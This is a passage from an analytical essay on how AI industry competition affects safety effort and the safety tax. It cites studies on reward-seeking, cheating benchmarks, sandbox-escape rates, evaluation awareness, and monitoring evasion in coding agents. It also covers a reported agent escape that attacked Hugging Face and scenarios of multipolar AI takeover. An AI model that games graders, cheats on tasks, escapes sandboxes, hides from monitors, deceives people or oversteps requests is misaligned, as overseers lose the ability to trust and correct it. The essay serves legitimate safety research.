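The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the government can pressure developers in other ways. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

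A developer that fears losing access to its market has a strong reason to cooperate, even with a nominally voluntary framework. How it cooperates depends on what officials want. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. If developers don't know which tests a model must pass, they may put more effort into their relationship with officials than into safety. Outsiders also can't tell whether the government held back a model because it was dangerous or for some other reason.

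## Whether industry structure changes the technical problem

Incentives and rules can change how much safety work developers do. A stronger claim is that they also change how much safety work a system needs (the required safety effort). The cleanest test would compare equally capable AI systems from industries with more and less competition, and measure how much work each one took to make safe. Research so far has tested only parts of this claim.

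### Which research AI automates first

AI can change the safety tax by doing research itself. Suppose $1 billion of capability work requires $100 million of safety work, a tax of 10 percent. AI then makes capability research ten times as productive and safety research twice as productive, so $1 billion buys capability work that used to cost $10 billion. Without AI, the matching safety work would have cost $1 billion, assuming the tax stayed at 10 percent at that level. It now costs $500 million, so the tax has risen to 50 percent. If safety research had become 20 times as productive instead, the tax would have fallen to 5 percent.

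Cotton-Barratt, who introduced safety tax curves, expects the safety tax on AI to peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. Before then, people still set the pace of research, so no field can get too far ahead. Much later, AI should be able to automate almost any research well, and the balance between safety and capability research will depend on where developers put their computing power. In between, AI may far surpass people in some fields but not in others. Cotton-Barratt thinks capability research is more likely to be ahead, because its results are easier to measure and safety research may need more philosophical judgment, but he isn't very confident about this. AI might also help rivals coordinate, which would make a high tax easier to manage.

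A race could widen the gap between capability research and safety research, since automating capability research gives a developer a better product sooner. The size of the gap also depends on how well AI can do safety research.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave teams of five AI agents up to 48 hours to reduce each of ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip and built on one another's results. Their top method reduced every failure, even on a test the agents never saw. Experienced researchers had proposed ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best idea for each, after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas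 and the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 for a researcher.

In an early trial of the same approach, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of a slightly stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, the unfinished version scored 65 percent on an alignment audit, close to the released version's 72 percent.

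All of these failures have tests that a computer can score. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only during tasks that last for days, which would make experiments much slower. Alignment might then improve more slowly than capability. The agents also cheated in 2.4 percent of their attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance.

AI is much worse at judging safety research that has no such test. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked AI models to pick the better of two research proposals, using 92 pairs on which experienced safety researchers had clear preferences. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for another researcher. Almost all the models scored close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the best on general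 tests of AI agents. The margin of error was about 10 percentage points, however. Fable 5 scored 69 percent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with human researchers.

This weakness may not be specific to safety. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with papers later published by the same research communities. The agents fell well short of the human researchers, more because they couldn't turn promising directions into the concrete approaches that researchers later pursued than because they missed those directions. If AI judges capability research just as badly, this weakness slows both safety and capability research and doesn't necessarily raise the tax.

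These studies show that automation can make some safety work far cheaper. They don't compare the savings with those on capability work, or show whether competition affects developers' choice of which research to automate.

### Training a model to please its grader

Competition might also push developers towards training methods that make their models harder to align. Developers improve a model's coding and reasoning partly through reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model may learn to do what its developer wants, or it may learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, which is called *reward-seeking*.

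The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026) told them apart by changing what a model believed. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Each copy then had to choose between finishing a coding task and keeping a promise.

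The table shows how often two versions of OpenAI's o3, from the same training run, broke the promise. Neither had received safety training.

| | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| **Earlier version** | 40% | 24% |
| **Later version** | 87% | 9% |

The later version depended far more on what it thought the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues argue that such a model is harder to make safe, because it can pass a safety test by working out what the test rewards. Safety training may also teach it only how to behave when something is grading it. A low rate of cheating wouldn't rule this out. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) gives the example of a model that decides not to rig a test because a grader would probably notice.

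The effect may not be universal. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and didn't find the effect.

Training can spread a behavior that the grader doesn't reward directly, if the behavior tends to accompany success. Suppose half of a model's attempts include reasoning about the grader, and these succeed 60 percent of the time, while the others succeed 40 percent of the time. If training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its success rate, the share with such reasoning rises to 60 percent after one round and 69 percent after two. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, a formula for this kind of selection, to AI training. In a simple artificial system, traits associated with high reward became more common and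 traits associated with low reward became less common, closely matching the formula.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) provides a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, with the aim of helping developers find and address the pressures that spread misaligned traits. Højmark and colleagues expect further reinforcement learning to increase reward-seeking, because following the grader's preferences scores well in many settings. A race might lead companies to do more of this training, but a monopolist might also do more of it to build a more capable system.

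Reinforcement learning can spread good traits too. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) followed a method from OpenAI and rewarded an open model for traits such as truthfulness. The model improved on several alignment tests, but the results were much weaker for other models.

Training choices therefore seem to affect how hard a model is to align. Højmark and colleagues compared versions of a model from one company, and van der Weij and colleagues studied the training process itself, but neither study tested whether developers in a closer race make different training choices.

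### Many agents and many users

An AI system that is safe by itself may be less safe in a group. If several agents share a task, each may leave the checking to the others, so a mistake may go unnoticed. A developer that tests its agents only one at a time might miss this problem.

Agents that serve different users could cause harm even if each one did what its user wanted. For example, agents that each pump water for one farm could drain a well that all the farms share, whereas a single agent working for all the farms could limit the total amount pumped.

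Preventing such problems would add to the required safety effort.

But these problems depend on how many agents people use and how the agents work together, not directly on the number of developers. A monopolist could sell every user a separate agent, while ten competing companies could each offer one shared agent to a whole town. Competition might still matter if it led companies to sell agents that put their own user first, or made it harder for agents from different companies to cooperate. More suppliers wouldn't necessarily be a safeguard, since their systems may share flaws.

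### Pressures outside any single system

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that competition could make AI dangerous even if no single system or company were mainly to blame. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he imagines companies handing their management to AI because companies that refuse fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with one another, too fast for governments to follow, and expand production until they have used up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need. In another version, AI replaces the engineers first, with the same result.

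Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning it tends to continue no matter who carries out each step. Repairing or shutting down one company's AI wouldn't stop it, because competition would push other companies to continue. Critch therefore wants to reduce the competitive pressure as well as align each system. His collaborator Thomas Krendl Gilbert, writing as tkgilbert, recommends looking at whether the market has monopolies and how it is regulated, rather than at what particular firms do.

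Paul Christiano replied that the systems in the story are misaligned in the ordinary sense. An aligned company would automate and produce just as much, but it would use the proceeds for its shareholders, who need air and water. He thinks preserving human values would reduce efficiency very little. If an AI system can identify a much better outcome for its owners but doesn't pursue it, he considers the system itself at fault.

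Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. A company's board might at first meet its AI chief executive regularly to correct its course, then drop the meetings because they slow the company down. Every board would like the others to keep meeting, but the boards fail to agree to do so. Christiano considers an AI that drifts from its owners' wishes unless it is checked often to be a central example of misalignment.

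The two positions are close, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an AI makes one seriously wrong decision in 10,000. If the board reviews its work after every 100 decisions, the chance of such an error between reviews is about 1 percent. If competition leads the board to wait for 10,000 decisions, the chance rises to 63 percent, and the AI could err only once in a million decisions to bring it back to 1 percent. Competition has then made the necessary standard of alignment a hundred times stricter. But if reviews count as safety work, the requirement hasn't changed, and the company is doing less of the work needed to meet it.

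One participant in the discussion suspects the dispute depends on how difficult the reviews are. If a small team could correct the AI in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned, but if correcting it took much of the effort that went into training it, Christiano's description fits better. Another participant expects well-aligned AI advisers to warn the few governments powerful enough to force a slowdown, which would remove most of the risk.

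*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, that dependence weakens, even if every AI system obeys its operator. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, who may then find it harder to protect their share of the economy. Aligned AI could help people notice and resist this loss of influence, but only if they had access to the AI and still had enough power to act.

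Both arguments rest on scenarios and economic reasoning. The discussion of Critch's story shows that conclusions can depend heavily on details a scenario leaves out, such as why an aligned company would stop serving its shareholders.

### The case for a fixed core

If alignment is as difficult as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, it hardly matters who builds the system. A more moderate view is that some of the difficulty would exist however the industry was structured.

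Alignment failures also occur without a commercial race. Højmark and colleagues mention a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin, and a pneumonia detector that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray. Both examples come from academic research. Each system learned something that usually accompanied the right answer, and this problem seems to arise from training itself.

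Similar failures recur across AI companies. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that reports on recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI describe the models cheating at tasks during training or testing. In July 2026, Anthropic published case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels used to monitor AI.

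The companies compete in the same market and use similar methods, which weakens this recurrence as evidence for a fixed core. Olmo 3, which didn't show the effect found in o3, comes from a nonprofit, the Allen Institute for AI. But the two models differ in too many other ways for us to learn much about competition by comparing them.

Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, offers a mathematical account of the part of the tax that belongs to the technology. An AI model represents information as long lists of numbers, which one can picture as positions in a space with many dimensions. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in this space and each capability to another. For a single capability at an angle α to safety, the tax rate is

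τ = cos² α.

The largest safety gain that leaves the capability unchanged is

B × √(1 − τ),

where B limits how far training can move the model. If the directions are at right angles, the tax is zero and the whole gain is free. At 60 degrees the tax rate is 25 percent and 87 percent of the gain is free, while at 30 degrees the rate is 75 percent and half of the gain is free. Because the rate is a square, it's the same whether moving towards safety weakens the capability or strengthens it. It therefore measures how closely the two are connected, rather than how much a developer loses.

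Part of the overlap exists only because a model has to fit many concepts into a limited space. If unrelated capabilities point in random directions, their contribution to the tax is about m ÷ d, where m is the number of these capabilities and d is the number of dimensions. With 400 such capabilities, this contribution falls from 10 percent at 4,000 dimensions to 1 percent at 40,000. The rest of the tax doesn't shrink with size. Young expects a tax to remain on persuasive writing, because persuasion and manipulation use the same skills, and on chemistry, because the same knowledge can help someone make dangerous compounds.

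These formulas do not include the number of developers. But developers choose how large their models are and which data they learn from, and Young treats the permanent part of the tax as a property of the data. The industry could therefore influence the tax on a particular model even if the geometry is the same for everyone. Young's predictions remain untested, though researchers could test them by measuring the angles before safety training and checking whether they predict which capabilities decline. The theory covers a model's average behaviour, not its response to deliberate attacks, and it assumes that developers have found the right safety direction.

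### Evidence and conjecture

There is experimental evidence that training methods affect how safely AI behaves, and so probably how much safety work it needs. There is also evidence that AI can do some safety research cheaply. Competition could plausibly change how much safety work is needed through either route, but this is still an inference. The added danger from groups of agents, Critch's scenario and gradual disempowerment are conjecture, though they concern harms that tests of a single system could easily miss.

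A small experiment could test whether competition changes the technical problem. Researchers could give several teams the same starting model and capability target, and offer half of them a prize for finishing first. Outsiders would then measure how much more work each finished model needed to meet a common safety standard. If the racing teams' models needed more, competition would have changed the technical problem as well as the effort spent on it.

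## What AI companies' behaviour shows

AI companies provide a rough version of that comparison every few months. They train similar models with similar methods, compete for many of the same customers and often release their products within weeks of each other. If their models still differ greatly in how safely they behave, the technology can't fully explain the difference. The record is less clear on whether competition contributes to it.

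### Twenty models and one test

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan gave 20 models the same 25 scenarios and calculated the share of runs in which each model cheated. It keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them.

An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times.

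| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| **GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI)** | 0.8% |
| **GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI)** | 1.1% |
| **Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic)** | 4.1% each |
| **Gemini 4 models (Google)** | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| **Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic)** | 14.1% |
| **Four open-weight models** | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| **Grok 4.7 (xAI)** | 50.9% |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google)** | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. The range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so its exact rank means little. But chance can't explain a gap of 62 percentage points. Large gaps also remain between models of the same age. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, for example, came out within a week of each other, and Hydrogen cheated in 18.6 percent of runs.

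Developers' choices therefore matter a lot, but the table doesn't show that competition drives those choices. Google's own models range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent, almost nine tenths of the gap across all the companies, even though Google faced much the same rivals when it built each of them.

The seven lowest rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers. This fits Armstrong and colleagues' race model, in which a developer with a larger lead can take more safety precautions without losing the race. Other explanations fit equally well. The leaders may have better researchers or more computing power, or their business customers may complain more about agents that cheat.

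Safety work that customers don't notice would be a better test of the race models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded eight companies on their policies and practices in its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ overall and Google DeepMind a C, while the other five got grades around D. No company got better than a D for preparing for catastrophic loss of control. One would expect this if companies neglect work that customers don't pay for. But the grades are a panel's judgments, and companies might also do badly because nobody yet knows how to prepare.

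The companies' ranking also depends on which danger is measured. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest in Gray Swan's test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. A company can be careful about one problem and careless about another, so a single ranking is a poor measure of its total safety effort.

### One developer over time

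Anthropic's tests of its own models show how much one company's results can change. It placed models in a sandbox, a closed test environment, with some protections deliberately removed, and recorded how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39 percent of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The rate for Opus 5.5, which came out before Mythos 5.2, was already 3.3 percent.

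Anthropic still had its competitors when it developed the second Mythos model, so a developer can evidently make this behaviour much rarer without competition easing. The figures don't show how Anthropic did it. It may have put more work into the problem, which would raise the supplied effort, or found a better method, which would lower the required effort.

Test results are less certain when a model suspects it is being tested. Mythos 5.2 expressed this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

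In the worst case, Mythos 5.2 would have suspected a test in 96 percent of Anthropic's scenarios and always behaved well when it did. All of the misbehaviour would then come from the other 4 percent, and the model would have misbehaved in more than three quarters of those. The low rate of misbehaviour alone can't rule this out, although the 96 percent figure comes from a different test, and a model that considers the possibility of a test may behave no differently because of it.

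The same problem affects comparisons between companies. If the most capable models recognise tests most often, the leading developers' newest models could score highest without behaving best. Reading a model's reasoning is less useful for detecting this if the reasoning is less revealing. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI found that the model respected restrictions more often than its predecessor but was harder to monitor through its written reasoning.

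Scores also depend on the instructions. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It cut the overall cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but four models cheated more. A company could look several times better or worse depending on which instructions the tester chose.

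Records of ordinary use avoid some of these problems. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about 2 percent of them, and severe cases of overstating success about as often. Some agents claimed approval they had never received, and others disabled tests after reasoning that they shouldn't. Researchers could track these rates over time for each developer, but differences between developers may partly reflect the different work that customers give their agents.

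### Safeguards that depend on competitors

The leading developers publish frameworks that set out which safeguards a dangerous model needs. Some frameworks make the company's safeguards depend on what its rivals do.

OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 saying that it "may adjust" its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) connects the change with growing pressure on developers to release models quickly.

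Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework was more general. It said the company's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

Anthropic's policy of October 2024 already allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones, but it would then have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government for regulation. In February 2026, Time reported, Anthropic dropped its promise not to train a model unless it had adequate safeguards in advance. Anthropic promised instead to match or exceed competitors' safety efforts, and to delay if it led the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

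The last condition makes caution depend on having a lead, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, so the promise is weakest when competitors are nearly level.

Anthropic and OpenAI both reason that once a rival has released a dangerous system, releasing another adds little risk. This is plausible for misuse, since criminals who can already get help with a cyberattack from one unprotected model may gain little from a second. The argument is weaker for misalignment, because each system can fail independently.

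These clauses are unusually direct evidence, since the companies themselves describe their safety effort as a response to competitors. But the clauses only permit a company to lower its safeguards. They don't show that a company has done so, or by how much it would.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework. It had concluded that the document, most of which dated from 2023, no longer suited the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

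### Shorter tests

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI gave staff and outside testers only days to evaluate new models, compared with six months for GPT-4, released in 2023. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. The newspaper's sources attributed the shorter testing time to competition.

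Race models predict this, and people close to the work gave competition as the reason. Yet the number of days spent on testing is an imperfect measure of effort. Over the same period, OpenAI was automating more of its tests and releasing more updates that didn't involve a large new training run. An automated test might finish overnight what once took a team a month, and a small update may need less testing than a new model. But automation doesn't help with a fault that nobody has thought to test for, and the person who tested GPT-4 described abilities that took time to find.

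### A pause and a cancelled release

OpenAI slowed down twice in the second half of 2026 while its rivals carried on. After its agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face in July, it paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to improve isolation, monitoring and alignment training. In early August it also slowed work on its upcoming model Astra because it couldn't rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the company's own framework required the second slowdown.

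Some of the new precautions are expensive. OpenAI now checks every token, the small pieces of text that a model processes, for signs of dangerous activity during its most advanced reinforcement learning. Constantin estimates that this takes about 20 percent more computing power, which would add about $100 million to the cost of a training run that otherwise used $500 million of computing power. This is a safety tax in the strict sense, because it doesn't make the model more capable. OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

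The pause shows that a developer will accept a delay for safety even in a close race. Competition may still have an effect, since a company with fewer rivals might have paused for longer or started monitoring sooner. OpenAI's knowledge of the danger changed in July, and the company responded much as a planner would after learning that the required effort was higher than expected. The pause was also short, at two weeks. In Gan's example with three laboratories, even a month's delay by all of them barely lowers the risk.

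Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) treats the pause as a move among competitors. It quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who considers the pause a positive sign and thinks laboratories should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. The article also lists several senior safety staff who had recently left OpenAI.

In the second slowdown, OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive. It also went beyond what people had asked of it without checking with them.

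OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is a real case of restraint under competition, but the company gave up fairly little. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before the cancellation. Customers already had a recent model. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, so OpenAI went without an improved model for between two and a half and seven weeks.

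The faults were also ones that paying customers would dislike. A harder test would be a model that customers loved but that showed signs of a danger they would never notice. The Next Web reported that Moonshot left cyberattack material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training and accepted a lower score on a hacking test, which is a little closer to that case.

OpenAI confirmed the cancellation only after The Wall Street Journal reported it. Other companies may have cancelled models without telling anyone, and some may have rushed out models they should have cancelled. Public cases are therefore weak evidence of how common either is.

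### How to measure the effect of competition

Researchers could look for the effect by comparing developers' safety effort before and after a rival's release. They would also need a second group of developers that the release barely affects, because testing times may be falling everywhere as tests become automated.

Suppose a company releases a strong coding model, and developers of competing coding models then cut their average pre-release testing from 40 days to 28. Over the same months, developers of medical models cut theirs from 30 days to 27. If both groups' testing times would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the release shortened testing by 9 days, which is the 12-day drop for coding models minus the 3-day drop for medical models.

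The researchers would also need to measure the test results. If models from the 28-day group showed no more faults in a private test like Gray Swan's, their developers may have become more efficient. If they showed more, the release had probably made the models less safe as well as speeding up their launch. The testers would have to use the same scenarios and instructions throughout and check how often each model suspected it was being tested.

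Rivals' releases are hard to use as evidence of how competition affects testing, because their timing isn't random. A company may launch its model early because it knows a competitor is about to launch, and a new training method may lead everyone to release at once. Events that remove a competitor for unrelated reasons would be more informative. Anthropic's forced withdrawal of its two most advanced models in June 2026 was one such event. If competition shortens testing, other developers had a reason to test for longer while those models were unavailable. But the models returned after 19 days, which may be too short to change a release plan. OpenAI was also limiting the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request then, so the two influences would be hard to separate.

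Most of the records needed to study competition's effect on safety are inside the companies, such as the hours testers worked, the computing power used for safety and the faults staff knew about at launch. Outsiders have started to get closer to this information. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its alignment, safeguards and monitoring from within the company. A study of competition would need comparable access at OpenAI's rivals.

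Researchers also have few developers to study. Five companies that each released six models would provide 30 cases a year, and the cases from one company would resemble each other. Researchers could probably detect a halving of testing time but might miss a 10% cut.

Such a study would measure how developers respond to a rival's release, not the effect of having more rivals. To estimate that effect, researchers would need to track safety effort through a merger or a new developer's entry, and separate the change in the number of companies from any change in their resources. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model and Polborn's give different predictions for this case.
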